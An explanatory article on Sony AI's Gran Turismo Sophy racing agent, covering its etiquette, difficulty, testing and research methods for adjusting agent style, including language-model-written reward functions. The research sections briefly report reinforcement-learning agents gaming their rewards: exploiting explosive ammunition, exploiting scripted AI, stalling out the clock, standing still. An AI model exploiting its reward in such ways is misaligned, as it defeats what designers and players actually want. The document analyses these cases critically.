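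The first release was open to anyone who had reached Collector Level 6, which took modest progress through the game. PlayStation.Blog explained that Sophy's cars displayed emoticons that reacted to events in the race. This was an easy way to make the agent seem sociable, but it probably did little for legibility, because the driver behind can't use an emoticon that appears after a bump to predict where the car will brake next.

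Version 2.0 mostly widened the range. It covered 95% of the game's car models, by Gran Turismo's count.

Version 2.1 let players choose Sophy's cars, change parts and tuning, and set how quickly tyres wore and fuel ran out. An agent that plans only about ten seconds ahead has almost no reason to save fuel for later laps, and Sony AI has not explained how the product handles this. Saving fuel also affects etiquette, because a driver who does it lifts off the throttle before a corner, and a following driver who doesn't expect that may run into the back of the car.

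Sony AI reports that it trained version 2.1 to show more sportsmanship, but gives no collision figures for the old and new versions. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't check it from that account.

The description of version 3.0 is harder to interpret. More "authentic" driving could be rougher, since real racing drivers block and squeeze one another. The Power Pack also introduced 24-hour races and race weekends with practice and qualifying. Qualifying tends to put drivers of similar speed next to each other on the grid, which should produce longer fights for position than a race in which the player starts last and passes slower cars.

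### Did the 2026 updates change Sophy?

Polyphony Digital split its Spec IV update for Gran Turismo 7 into two parts. The first came out in October 2026, and the second is due on 10 December.

Sources conflict on whether the October part of the Spec IV update included improvements to Sophy. Gematsu's *Gran Turismo 7 'Spec IV' update announced* (2026) lists Sophy's "next evolution" as planned for December and mentions nothing about Sophy for October. However, Multiplayer.it's *La seconda parte di Spec IV di Gran Turismo 7* includes improvements to Sophy among the features that arrived in October. It is therefore uncertain whether Sophy's driving changed then.

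The December part should bring larger changes. According to TecStudio's *Gran Turismo 7 recebe sete carros e Autumn Ring em atualização* (2026), which relays a GamingBolt report, players will no longer need the Power Pack to race version 3.0. The agent will also support more circuits, wet tracks and a new type of start.

Wet tracks will test Sophy's etiquette because nervous drivers brake even earlier on them. Slowing from 50 to 20 metres per second before a corner takes 105 metres at a braking rate of 10 metres per second squared, but 150 metres if rain cuts the rate to 7. A nervous driver who allows 20% more room than necessary brakes 30 metres too early in the wet, compared with 21 in the dry, and Sophy has to expect this when following one.

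None of the announcements describes a change in etiquette. Polyphony's president, Kazunori Yamauchi, did not mention Sophy when he introduced the update. Yamauchi (2026), in *Gran Turismo 7 Spec IV update launching in two parts*, wrote of making the game "more welcoming and enjoyable for everyone", which differs from the original aim of the Sophy project.

### From beating champions to an achievable race

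The original agent was meant to compete against top drivers and improve their experience of the game, according to Gran Turismo's page on it. By version 2.1, Sony AI's Peter Wurman was describing the goal as an "achievable, fun racing experience" for both beginners and advanced racers. In Sony AI's release announcement (2025), he credited Polyphony and Yamauchi with teaching the team about game design.

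Ordinary players need a realistic chance of doing well, so Sophy now has to be beatable. Its published reward functions don't encourage this, since none of them considers whether the other driver is enjoying the race. If the commercial versions use similar reward functions, the player's chance of winning has to come from something else, such as the choice of car or a difficulty setting.

The new aim also changes what good manners require, because the same move can be fair against one driver and nasty against another. Suppose a player is 5 metres behind a Sophy car on a straight and closing at 5 metres per second. The player pulls left to pass, and Sophy moves left to block. The player must lose the extra 5 metres per second before the gap closes. If the player takes t seconds to react, the braking required is

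5² / (2 × (5 − 5t)) metres per second squared.

An expert who reacts in 0.25 seconds needs to brake at 3.3 m/s², which is easy. A beginner who takes 0.8 seconds to notice Sophy's move, decide what to do and reach the brake needs 12.5 m/s², which is more than most road cars can manage. The beginner will probably hit Sophy from behind.

The block may be legal, since the 2021 regulations let a defending driver change direction once. A rule that blames the follower in a rear-end collision would blame the beginner. The expert sees this as good hard racing, but the beginner has just crashed into a car that swerved in front of them.

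A more considerate agent would still defend, but earlier. If comfortable braking is 5 metres per second squared, the expert needs a gap of at least 3.75 metres when Sophy moves across, and the beginner needs at least 6.5 metres. The same etiquette applies in both cases, that Sophy shouldn't move across when the driver behind can no longer respond, but the gap this requires depends on the driver.

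The effect of too much caution also depends on the player's skill. A beginner may be grateful when Sophy gives up a corner, but an expert who wanted to fight for it will find the race dull. Being polite to experts therefore often means competing hard for position.

Sony AI also wants Sophy to inspire players to improve their technique. Players who copy its braking points may also copy how it treats other cars. If Sophy often brushes rivals, beginners may come to think this is normal and do the same in online races, where contact can lower their Sportsmanship Rating. An agent that people learn from therefore probably needs to drive more cleanly than one they only race against.

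### How do you slow down a champion?

The Power Pack has difficulty levels, and Gematsu lists a new one for advanced players among the December additions. Sony AI's account of Sophy's first five years does not explain how the team produced opponents of different strengths. Alisa Devlic, a scientist at Sony AI, hopes for performance levels "personalized" to each player, which suggests they do not exist yet.

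A studio could slow down an agent in several ways, and each would affect its conduct:

| Method | Likely effect on manners |
|---|---|
| Give the agent a less powerful car | It corners as before but loses ground on the straights, where passing is easiest |
| Use a policy saved earlier in training | It is slower but also clumsier, so it may hit more cars |
| Add random mistakes | A follower cannot predict when it will brake |
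| Make it ease off when the player falls behind | The race stays close, but the player may feel that the win was a gift |
| Train a separate policy for a slower pace | Its driving can be consistent, but the studio has another policy to train and test |

The less powerful car leaves a tested policy unchanged, so it looks like the safest choice, but it does nothing about the late block in the example above. A beginner who catches a slow Sophy car on a straight may meet the same defence as a champion would.

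A hypothetical example shows why pace alone is not enough. Suppose experts rate a hard-defending Sophy 9 out of 10 and a gentle one 4, while beginners rate them 3 and 8. If 80% of players are beginners, the hard version averages 4.2 and the gentle one 7.2. A studio that shipped only one version would choose the gentle one and disappoint the experts. If it offered both and each player chose the one they preferred, the average would be 8.2.

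Difficulty is only a rough guide to what a player wants, though, because some fast drivers dislike contact and some beginners enjoy it. Researchers have since built agents whose aggressiveness can vary independently of their speed, which would let a studio offer a separate setting for each.

### Testing on a thousand consoles

Sony AI had to make one agent drive hundreds of different cars before it could work on driving style, because an agent that misjudges how its car brakes will hit other cars even if its reward function encourages polite driving.

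Patrick MacAlpine, a researcher on the team, used SHAP analysis to find which facts about a car mattered most. SHAP estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output, based on how the output changes when that input is added to various combinations of the others. The drivetrain, which determines how the engine's power reaches the wheels, was one of the most important features. The car's dry weight was a poor predictor of how it behaved in a race.

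Another engineer, Florian Fuchs, found that Sophy drove better when the network processed a car's fixed properties separately from changing race conditions. The network could then learn what racing situations have in common before factoring in the particular car.

The number of combinations explains why the company needed so many consoles. Sophy could drive each car on any of nine dry tyre compounds. With 340 cars and nine tracks, that makes

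340 × 9 × 9 = 27,540 combinations.

If each got one ten-minute race in real time, the races would take about 191 days on a single console and less than five hours on a thousand. MacAlpine said that running automated tests in parallel on more than 1,000 PlayStations helped Polyphony meet tight release deadlines.

Even this fleet could not test everything. A list of 340 cars gives 57,630 pairs of different cars. Testing each pair once on every track, with one type of tyre, would take the thousand consoles about three and a half days, and a full grid of mixed cars has far too many combinations to test. Version 2.1 then also let players retune the cars.

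Sony AI does not say what the tests measured. Tests at this scale would reliably detect small changes in anything a console can count. Suppose contact time averages 1.0 second a race, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds between races, and rises to 1.2 seconds in a new version. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.95 seconds with 20 races per version, too large to detect the change, but only about 0.04 seconds with 10,000. A studio could use such tests to check that each game update had not changed Sophy's driving.

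Large numbers also help with rare failures. If n independent races pass without a certain kind of failure, there is a standard 95% upper limit on how often it happens, of about

3 / n.

After 27,540 clean races, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 9,200. If customers drove a million races a month, that limit would allow more than a hundred failures a month.

The limit also assumes that customers' races resemble the tests. Having people play on a thousand consoles every night is impractical, so most of the test opponents were presumably programs. Beginners do things that programs may never do, such as braking in the middle of a straight or rejoining the track sideways. Sony AI had already learned this in 2021, when its agents moved aside for human lunges that no AI opponent had made. More consoles would not have exposed the problem unless someone had thought to include a driver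 who behaved that way.

The consoles also cannot measure whether a beginner would find a legal block hostile. A studio could test for late blocks by counting how often Sophy moves across with less than 6.5 metres to spare. But people would first have to complain about late blocks, or a designer anticipate the complaint, and someone would still have to choose the distance.

### What is known about players' reactions

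Most of the praise for Sophy's conduct comes from Sony or from people Sony chose to quote. Gran Turismo's page has testimonials from four accomplished drivers. Emily Jones said she "got a lot of inspiration" from racing Sophy, and Shotaro Ryu thought AI agents would be "great companions for drivers". None of the four comments on whether Sophy left enough room or defended fairly. They were also describing Sophy as it was before its commercial release.

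Sony AI's five-year account includes long quotes from its own researchers and executives, but none from customers. It reports no controlled study of players or count of collisions between Sophy and customers. It also mentions a 2024 industry award for the best overall use of AI in gaming, which is weak evidence about Sophy's sportsmanship.

The fan site GTPlanet filmed its own races against version 2.0, according to a thread attached to its *Gran Turismo 7 Spec II Revealed*. Unlike a testimonial, footage like this lets viewers judge each incident for themselves. But it shows only how Sophy treats one driver, and a practised driver may never provoke the behaviour that upsets beginners.

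Player complaints are also hard to interpret without knowing the player's skill, the difficulty level and the version of the game. After racing the same policy, one player may call Sophy too rough because they reacted late to a block, while another may call it too timid because they wanted a harder fight.

A fairly simple study could separate these effects. Beginners and experts would each race two versions of Sophy that are equally fast but differ in how hard they defend, without knowing which is which. The players would rate each race for fairness and enjoyment, and stewards would review any contact between cars. If beginners and experts preferred different versions, the studio would have good evidence that its difficulty levels should change how hard Sophy defends as well as how fast it drives.

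## How much control can designers keep over an agent's style?

A studio that wants Sophy to defend gently against beginners and hard against experts has to change how it drives without making it clumsier. This is easy in principle with a scripted car, because a programmer can find and edit the line of code that makes it block a rival. A trained network's behaviour depends instead on hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, and nobody can tell by looking at them which ones make the car block.

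### What designers give up when they stop scripting

A scripted agent does only what its author wrote. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) gives an inside account of the trade-offs of scripting at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA). In the football game EA SPORTS FC 25, a finite state machine positioned the goalkeeper. To cover every situation, developers had made it so large that it was hard to maintain, and the goalkeeper's sudden switches between states looked unnatural. In the shooter Battlefield 6, scripted soldiers often follow their paths rigidly and fail to react to their surroundings.

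EA's researchers replaced only the goalkeeper's positioning with a learned policy and kept the rest of the script. This limits the damage a bad policy can do, because the script still handles the save even if the goalkeeper is badly positioned. Playtesters found the new goalkeeper more believable and human-like, and its save ratio was 10% higher.

The researchers also planned for players who look for a weakness after release that lets them score repeatedly. They can train the agent further in the situation players are exploiting, which takes two to four hours, compared with about 12 for a full training run. But each repair raises the risk that the agent will forget something else it had learned, so a studio can't keep patching the same agent forever.

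Some tactics that nobody programmed are welcome. Capobianco and colleagues gave a Gran Turismo agent an adjustable penalty for tyre wear. When they made the penalty negative, which rewarded the agent for wearing out its tyres, it learned to drift, sliding the car through corners on purpose.

Some learned behaviours are unwelcome. Ubisoft (2022) describes one that exploited a weak point in a game's scripted AI, which the designer had not intended. Ubisoft attributes this to a reward that left out some of what the designer cared about, an omission that is harder to avoid when the desired behaviour is more complex.

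Even one simple style preference needs tuning. In Microsoft's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, a robot has to walk around two walls to reach a trophy. If it is rewarded only for reaching the trophy, it walks too close to the walls. If the reward for style is too large, it keeps too far away, and with a balanced reward it takes a more central path. To spare designers from adjusting raw numbers by hand, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) suggested in *Acting with Style* that a style could be learned from people's preferences and the ratio between rewards automated.

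Developers have tried to regain control by training a separate agent for each style, training one agent with an adjustable style, and correcting a finished agent as it plays.

### A separate agent for each style

The South Korean company NCSOFT took the most direct route in its online game Blade & Soul, which includes duels of up to three minutes between two players. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to fight these duels. Each earned 10 points for a win and lost 10 for a defeat, and it also gained or lost points as the difference between the two fighters' health changed. The researchers then added three terms to make the agents more or less aggressive:

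| Style term | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each tenth of a second | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of own health against the opponent's | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |

These small numbers add up over a duel. A duel that lasts the full three minutes has 1,800 steps, so the time penalty can take as much as 14.4 points from the aggressive agent before discounting, which is more than the agent earns for winning.

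The terms had a large effect. The aggressive agent's matches lasted 67 seconds on average, the balanced agent's 92 and the defensive agent's 180. The time limit is 180 seconds, so the defensive agent ran out the clock in practically every match. The designers had asked for caution, but many human opponents would call this stalling.

All three agents trained for two weeks against a shared pool of one another's earlier versions. In a separate test, Oh and colleagues compared this with giving each style its own pool. Against opponents that were new to both kinds of agent, the shared pool raised the defensive agent's win rate from 56.5% to 75.3% but left the aggressive agent's at about 65%. The researchers explain that an agent that attacks constantly forces every opponent to fight back, so its matches are similar whoever it faces.

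NCSOFT then tested the agents against professionals, with an average delay of 230 milliseconds on the agents' decisions to match the professionals' reaction time. Two former world champions played as many matches as they liked against each style, and three other professionals played at the game's 2018 world championship:

| Agent's wins and losses | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
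| Tests against two former champions | 9–1 | 4–5 | 5–3 |
| World championship event | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Total | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

NCSOFT reported that its agents won 21 of 34 matches, or 62%. More than half of those wins came from the aggressive agent, and at the championship event the agents won only three of seven matches.

Interviews after the first tests showed that human players often need a break between exchanges, which the aggressive agent never allowed them. NCSOFT had equalised reaction times but not stamina. The aggressive opponent its designers wanted was therefore also tireless, although the reward function has no term for fatigue.

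Training separate agents gives a studio a few styles that it can test thoroughly. Oh and colleagues point out that their weights could take any value, allowing a spectrum of aggressiveness, but with this method each new point on it needs another agent. Switching agents during play is also risky, as Sophy's mid-turn spin in July 2021 showed.

### One agent that takes its style as an input

Researchers at Ubisoft avoided training a new agent for every play style by letting a single agent observe its own reward weights. In *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) used this method to produce a continuum of styles, because designers have to anticipate the many ways people might play a game. In a follow-up the same year, they instead gave the agent measurements of play style as input, so that it could reproduce the styles of real players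 when testing new levels.

According to Capobianco and colleagues, those experiments used a small turn-based game. Their own *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, published by Sony in July 2026, applies the idea to Gran Turismo 7 and to Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game whose heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like machines. The agent's reward has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for style:

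r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + θ₁r₁(s, a) + θ₂r₂(s, a) + … + θ_N r_N(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and each numbered r is the reward for one style, such as dealing damage with traps. Each θ is a style parameter that sets how much its style counts. A positive value encourages the style, zero is neutral, and a negative value discourages it. The agent observes the θs along with the state of the game, so it can learn a different way of playing for each setting. If it could not see them, it would have to learn one compromise for all settings.

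The researchers draw new style settings at the start of each training episode and keep them fixed until it ends. The agent in Horizon has 18 adjustable styles, and many of them conflict. For example, Aloy can't fight mainly with her spear and mainly with a bow. So in 87% of episodes the researchers switch on only one style, at a random strength. In 10% they give all 18 styles random strengths, and in 3% they switch every style off. The agent became much worse when they drew all the strengths independently in every episode, presumably because it spent most of its practice on contradictory requests. It also did worse when it practised each style only at the strength they would later test.

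Each time the researchers train on a stored moment of play, they also score it under four extra style settings. Suppose Aloy shoots a machine with an arrow in an episode that rewards spear fighting. The shot earns no style points, but it would have earned some in an episode that rewarded the bow. The researchers can score the same shot both ways because a style changes only the reward, not what the arrow does. Without this rescoring, the agent won less often and followed its style requests less closely.

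In Gran Turismo, adjustable penalties for fuel use and tyre wear let the agent, Sophy, drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but made each lap two to three seconds slower. Such penalties could make up for Sophy's short planning horizon, because it loses points as soon as it burns any fuel.

### A control for aggressiveness

The Gran Turismo setting most relevant to etiquette controls how close the agent may come to other cars. It consists of two distances, a lengthwise margin of 0 to 2 metres and a sideways margin of 0 to 1 metre, which together define a penalty region around each rival. If d_lon and d_lat are the actual gaps between the two cars' bodies, and ξ_lon and ξ_lat are the chosen margins, then the penalty at each step is

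P = min(0, d_lon − ξ_lon) + min(0, d_lat − ξ_lat),

which the researchers add up over all nearby rivals. With a sideways margin of 0.75 metres, for example, a gap of 0.5 metres costs the agent 0.25 points a step. Taken literally, the formula would also penalise the agent for being alongside a rival at any distance, since the lengthwise gap is then zero. The researchers presumably apply it only when the rival is inside both margins.

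This penalty begins before cars touch, so it can discourage an agent from intimidating a rival by driving very close. Sophy's original collision penalties took effect only on contact.

Capobianco and colleagues trained the agent at Le Mans with a pool of 530 cars. They tested it in four-lap races between five identical cars and averaged the results over 50 models of racing car. In each race, they varied the sideways margins of two cars that started either at the front or towards the back. With small margins, the cars towards the back gained more places and won more often, but hit more cars. At the front, small margins made the agent block harder and lose fewer places, again with more collisions. With large margins, it drove timidly and backed away when another car approached.

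So this kind of aggression helped the agent win, unlike the kind that Muslimani and colleagues produced by changing the weights on collisions and overtaking. The comparison is rough because the two teams tested their agents against different opponents.

A made-up pass shows how such settings change a decision. The agent can squeeze past its rival in a corner now, leaving 0.3 metres between the cars, or wait for the next straight and leave 0.7 metres. Either way the cars are side by side for one second, or ten decisions. Squeezing past is worth 25 points of task reward, and waiting is worth 22 because the gain comes later. Let θ be a weight on the closeness penalty, and count only the sideways gap:

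| Weight θ | Sideways margin | Squeeze past now | Wait for the straight | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 25 − 2 = 23 | 22 | Squeeze |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 25 − 4 = 21 | 22 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.75 m | 25 − 4.5 = 20.5 | 22 − 0.5 = 21.5 | Wait |

Either doubling the weight or widening the margin makes waiting the better choice. With the margin at 0.5 metres, the agent's choice switches at a weight of exactly 1.5. Raising the weight from 0 to 1.4 therefore has no effect in this corner, but a further increase to 1.6 makes the agent wait. Over a whole race the effect is smoother, because the switch happens at a different weight in each corner, but the designer still has to watch the agent drive to find out what a setting does.

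The example also shows that the weight discourages squeezing past but doesn't forbid it. Suppose the straight comes after the finish line, so that waiting is worth only 5 points. At a weight of 2, squeezing past is worth 21 and is again the better choice. The agent leaves its rival room when it loses little by doing so, but not when the race is at stake. Stewards expect drivers to leave room on the last lap too.

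Ubisoft suggests specifying behaviour through constraints instead of adding more terms to a summed reward. A racing studio might require the agent to spend no more than 1% of its time within half a metre of another car, then train it to go as fast as it can within that limit. The studio would still have to choose the percentage and the distance, but if training enforced the limit, the agent could not exceed it to make a valuable pass.

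### Style against winning in Horizon Forbidden West

The larger test of Sony's method was in Horizon. Capobianco and colleagues trained five copies of the agent from different random starting points. Each copy fought 19 kinds of machine in three places under 20 style requests, with ten battles for every combination, for 57,000 battles in total. The requests were each of the 18 styles at nearly full strength, a default with no style, and a request to avoid one powerful weapon, the Skykiller.

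The researchers gave each style a score between 0 and 1. For most styles this is the share of damage that the agent dealt in the requested way, and for styles about removing parts it is the share of the machine's parts of that type that came off. A few of the results show how much the styles differ:

| Requested style | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 92% |
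| Melee (spear fighting) | 0.90 | 83% |
| Damage while the machine is stunned by shock | 0.41 | 99% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 96% |

The agent mostly did as requested, but sometimes lost the fight as a result. Melee is the clearest case, because a spear is a poor weapon against a large machine. The researchers could move the melee win rate between nearly 100% and 40% by varying the weight. The 40% is far below the 83% in the table, so it presumably comes from harder-than-average fights.

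A low style score may mean that the agent ignored the request or that the request was difficult to fulfil. To find out which, Capobianco and colleagues trained specialists that practised only one style. The shock specialist scored 0.56, compared with 0.41 for the adjustable agent, but it won only 71% of its fights. The canister specialist was worse on both measures, with a score of 0.34 and a win rate of 65%. A separate agent for each style is therefore not always more faithful, even though it takes more training. The researchers suggest that practising the other styles taught the adjustable agent skills that the specialists never learned.

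The agent also changed style quickly. When asked to switch weapons mid-fight, it selected the new one after 3.5 steps on average, or 0.7 seconds, and still won nearly every fight. It did this even though the style had never changed during a training episode.

When asked for a part-removal style, the agent removed more than twice as many parts as it otherwise did, so the styles worked by that measure. But the reward was the same whether the agent removed a part intact or destroyed it. The agent exploited this by using the Skykiller's explosive ammunition, which often removes several parts at once. The researchers call this a crude strategy.

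The size of the reward caused another odd result. Each removed part was worth 1,000 points before the style weight was applied, while all the damage needed to destroy a Burrower, the weakest machine, was worth about 3. In one set of 1,140 fights against Burrowers, the agent never lost, but 57 fights ran out of time. The researchers think it was chasing the machine around, looking for the perfect shot. An adjustable style lets designers control how strongly the agent pursues a goal, but they can still define that goal badly.

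### Asking for a result

A designer who raises a weight asks for more of something without saying how much. In December 2025, Cilan and Özgövde proposed giving the agent a target instead, in *UBCL* (Uniform Behavior Conditioned Learning). They built a small game for two teams of two, in which players score by collecting coins, collecting diamonds near dangerous characters, or killing opponents. Six numbers describe how someone plays: the shares of the score that come from coins, diamonds and kills, the total score, the distance from the teammate, and how much of the map the player visits.

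At each step the agent observes its current numbers, b, and its target, b*. Its reward is

r = λ × (‖bₜ₋₁ − b*‖ − ‖bₜ − b*‖) / ‖b*‖,

where the double bars measure distance and λ is a constant. The agent gains points for moving closer to the target and loses them for moving away. Suppose its target is to earn 40% of its score from kills, and it has earned 20% that way so far. If the other numbers stay the same, a kill brings it closer and earns points. Once it has reached 60%, the same kill costs it points, and it should go and collect coins.

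Cilan and Özgövde also trained a version of Ubisoft's weight-based agent in their game. Its behaviour clustered at the extremes, while the UBCL agent's also covered the middle. The UBCL agent was most accurate on the shares of the score and had the most trouble with the distance from its teammate, since the teammate had its own target and might walk away. The researchers tested the method only in their own game, so how well it works in a commercial one is still unknown.

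Targets are convenient for imitating a particular player, because a game can calculate the same six numbers for a person as for an agent. But they are a risky way to specify manners. If a studio used a typical driver's contact time as the target, a racing agent that had driven cleanly for most of the race would earn points by bumping another driver. For manners, a studio usually wants an upper limit instead.

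The measure of aggressiveness is also narrow. If two players each earn 40% of their score from kills, they get the same value even if one fights openly and the other ambushes people who are collecting coins.

### Correcting a finished agent as it plays

Style parameters have to be part of the agent's training, so they can't help a studio that discovers an unwanted habit afterwards. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changed the original Sophy's driving without retraining it or knowing its reward function. Sophy could keep its car stable on the simulated grass at the edge of the track, so it often drove there to save time. This would be dangerous on real grass, and the researchers wanted Sophy to stay on the course.

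Their method puts a planner between Sophy and the car. At each step, the planner works out what Sophy would do over the next few moments, using a learned model to predict how the car will move. It then generates many slightly different versions of that plan and scores them. It blends the versions into a new plan, with much more weight on those that scored well, and starts again at the next step. Apart from discounting and a technical correction, each action in a plan scores

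r_new + ω′ log π(a | s).

The first term is the new requirement, here a penalty for leaving the course. In the second, π(a | s) is the probability that Sophy itself would choose action a in situation s, and ω′ sets how much weight that probability gets. This term substitutes for the original reward because a well-trained policy gives a low probability to actions that would greatly reduce that reward.

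Suppose, to simplify, that Sophy would cut across the grass with probability 50% and stay on the tarmac with probability 5%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.7 and −3.0. If ω′ is 1, staying on the tarmac is the better choice when the penalty for grass exceeds 2.3. If the probability of staying on the tarmac were only 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed 6.2. A stronger habit therefore takes a larger penalty to correct.

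When Wang and colleagues left out the second term, the car could not complete a lap. They point out that a car can obey a rule against leaving the course by standing still. Sophy had once learned to do something similar at the roadside, when its collision penalties were heaviest.

The full method worked well, as did a slower alternative called Residual-SAC, which trains a new policy on top of the old one:

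| Version | Lap time | Steps off the course per lap | Laps of driving data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Sophy | 117.77 s | 93.1 | – |
| With the planner | 123.34 s | 9.0 | About 2,000 |
| With the planner, after fine-tuning | 122.93 s | 4.4 | About 2,100 |
| Residual-SAC | 130.00 s | 0.9 | More than 80,000 |

Changing Sophy's behaviour with the planner took about 2,100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for the alternative, a reduction of more than 97%. The planner needed about 2,000 of those laps to learn how the car moves, and they account for most of the improvement. Sony AI's figure of as few as 100 laps covers only the fine-tuning that followed. After 2,000 laps, Residual-SAC could not yet finish a lap. It eventually had the fewest steps off the course, but it lost about 12 seconds a lap, compared with 5 for the planner.

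Sony AI suggests that people could use the method to make Sophy drive conservatively or to suit their own preferences. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because it measured only lap times and time off the course. The edge of a track doesn't move, but to leave a rival room, the planner would also have to predict what the other driver will do, including in response to Sophy. Its prediction errors would grow with every step it looked ahead.

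### Who chooses the setting, and what counts as courteous?

Capobianco and colleagues let the user choose the balance between style and performance. This is sensible for fuel saving, because the person who asks for it also accepts the slower laps. But when an agent is aggressive, its opponents have to put up with it. A player racing alone against a field of Sophy cars can choose the setting for themselves. If two friends share the race, the one who enjoys contact may choose it for both. The penalty is a sum over rivals, so a studio could in principle set a different margin for each rival, but in Sony's training every car in a race had the same margins.

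Designers also have to decide when the setting may change. If Gran Turismo's agent responded as quickly as Horizon's, a studio could make it more aggressive whenever the player took the lead. A player who has learned over three laps that a Sophy car leaves a metre of room might then find it leaving 20 centimetres. Even if both settings are acceptable, the change makes the agent harder to predict, and at racing speed the player may not notice it until they crash. Showing the setting before the race and keeping it fixed would avoid this.

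Choosing a value is hard because the margins don't measure what racing etiquette requires. The 2021 regulations require a driver to leave a rival one car's width of track, but the sideways margin measures only the gap between the two cars, so no value guarantees the rival that much room. Even at the largest setting, an agent could stay a full metre from its rival while drifting steadily outwards until the rival ran out of road, and it would lose no points.

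A large margin may also reward discourteous opponents. The penalty applies whichever driver closed the gap, so the agent backs away from a rival who crowds it, a weakness Sony AI's engineers had feared in 2021.

To help choose a value, stewards could watch races at several margins and mark each incident they would penalise. The studio could then use the smallest margin that drew almost no penalties. Experts ranked videos for Muslimani and colleagues, but a ranking doesn't show where acceptable driving begins. The studio would have to repeat the steward test for different speeds and types of corner, since half a metre is generous in a hairpin but alarmingly close at 300 km/h.

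## Can a language model turn "be a good sport" into a reward function?

Even an agent with adjustable styles needs somebody to define each style as a formula. Most people can easily say what they want but can't write such a formula. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma and colleagues tried using a large language model to turn the instruction "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" into a reward function. They made the instruction vague on purpose so that it wouldn't include their own ideas about a good reward function.

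In a talk quoted by Sony AI, its chief scientist Peter Stone, a co-author of the paper, calls choosing a reward function part of the "art" of reinforcement learning. Earlier systems had automated some of this work. Eureka generated many reward functions and kept those whose agents scored best, but it needed a numerical measure of success, and a measure of sportsmanship is about as hard to write as the reward function itself. Text2Reward used people's comments instead, which is laborious when there are many agents to watch. Ma and colleagues wanted to try many reward functions while asking a person to comment on only one agent per round.

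### From a sentence to a trained agent

At the start of a round, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives the instruction and a list of the data the game provides about the cars and the track. It does not receive the game's code, so it relies on what it learned about racing and physics in training. It first describes a few reward components in English, then writes each one as a short Python snippet and suggests weights for them. The system runs the code on random data and sends any code that crashes back to the model with the error message, until it has ten working reward functions.

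A filter keeps five of the ten reward functions. The researchers train an agent on each for 300 epochs, a fifth of the usual length, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in pairs. One of the researchers then watches the best agent and writes comments on its driving.

In the next round, GPT-4o receives those comments, the best agent's reward function and a record of how much each component contributed during training. It can reweight, rewrite, add or drop components, although the prompt discourages big changes. After four rounds, the researchers train new agents on the last chosen reward function for the full 1,500 epochs.

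This saves people's time, but not computing time. A full training run for Sophy takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. If the time scales with the number of epochs, each short run takes about two days, and the 20 agents trained over four rounds use about 40 days of processor time before the final training starts.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

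The filter is there to avoid training agents on bad reward functions. Whenever GPT-4.1 compares two agents, the system saves its verdict and a recording of each agent's driving, called a trajectory. A new reward function can score those recordings without any training. If it gives a higher average reward to the recording that GPT-4.1 preferred, it agrees with the verdict. The trajectory alignment coefficient is

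σ = (2P − D) / D,

where D is the number of verdicts and P is the number that the reward function agrees with. A function that agrees with 8 of 10 verdicts scores (16 − 10)/10 = 0.6. Complete agreement scores 1, complete disagreement scores −1, and a function that guesses scores about 0.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the coefficient in a form that also allows for ties. The paper uses the example of a driving task in which a reward function gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who is safe nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the function ranks this driver above one who stays parked.

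Many people would rather the car stayed parked than was driven riskily. The four options (safe, risky, parked and crashed) make six pairs, and someone who objects only to ranking risky above parked agrees with the function on five of them, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the crash penalty were more than 90 points, the risky driver would average less than zero and the coefficient would rise to 1. Calculating the coefficient can therefore show that a penalty is too small before anybody trains an agent with the function.

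In Ma and colleagues' experiment, however, the filter had too little data. It had no verdicts in the first round and gained only ten per round, so it had 30 by the fourth. When the researchers later tested it on verdicts from all their runs, it needed about 100 to do clearly better than guessing.

The ten verdicts are also weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because they come from comparing just five recordings. If the verdicts are consistent with one another, a reward function that ranked the recordings at random would agree with at least eight of them, for a score of 0.6 or better, about 12% of the time. Among ten such functions, at least one would score that well 71% of the time. The researchers concluded that the filter probably did little to improve their results.

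### What the model wrote about contact

Over ten runs, GPT-4o wrote 200 reward functions. Ma and colleagues describe their components by category instead of publishing the code. These are the categories most relevant to conduct:

| Component | What it does | Share of reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Penalises collisions, or rewards continuous safe driving | 100% |
| Track boundary | Penalises leaving the track | 100% |
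| Driving smoothness | Penalises jerky or inhuman movements | 91% |
| Clean overtake | Rewards passing a rival without a collision | 59% |
| Off-track overtake | Penalises passing a rival while off the track | 3.5% |

The list resembles Sophy's hand-made reward function but differs in rewarding an overtake only if it is clean. Sophy's passing bonus applies even when the agent shoves its way past, so a separate penalty has to outweigh it. If a pass earns 25 points and contact loses 10, that agent still gains 15. It would lose 10 if the bonus required a pass without contact.

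How well this works depends on what counts as a clean pass. The prompt required every component to work from the current and previous snapshots of the race. Unless those snapshots include a running record of contact, a component can't detect that the agent shoved its rival a second before passing. The agent would still receive the collision penalty for the shove, but it would also receive the reward for a clean pass. A component that rewards giving back a place after an accidental nudge would be hard to write for the same reason. None of the ten most common categories concerns blame, blocking or leaving a rival room.
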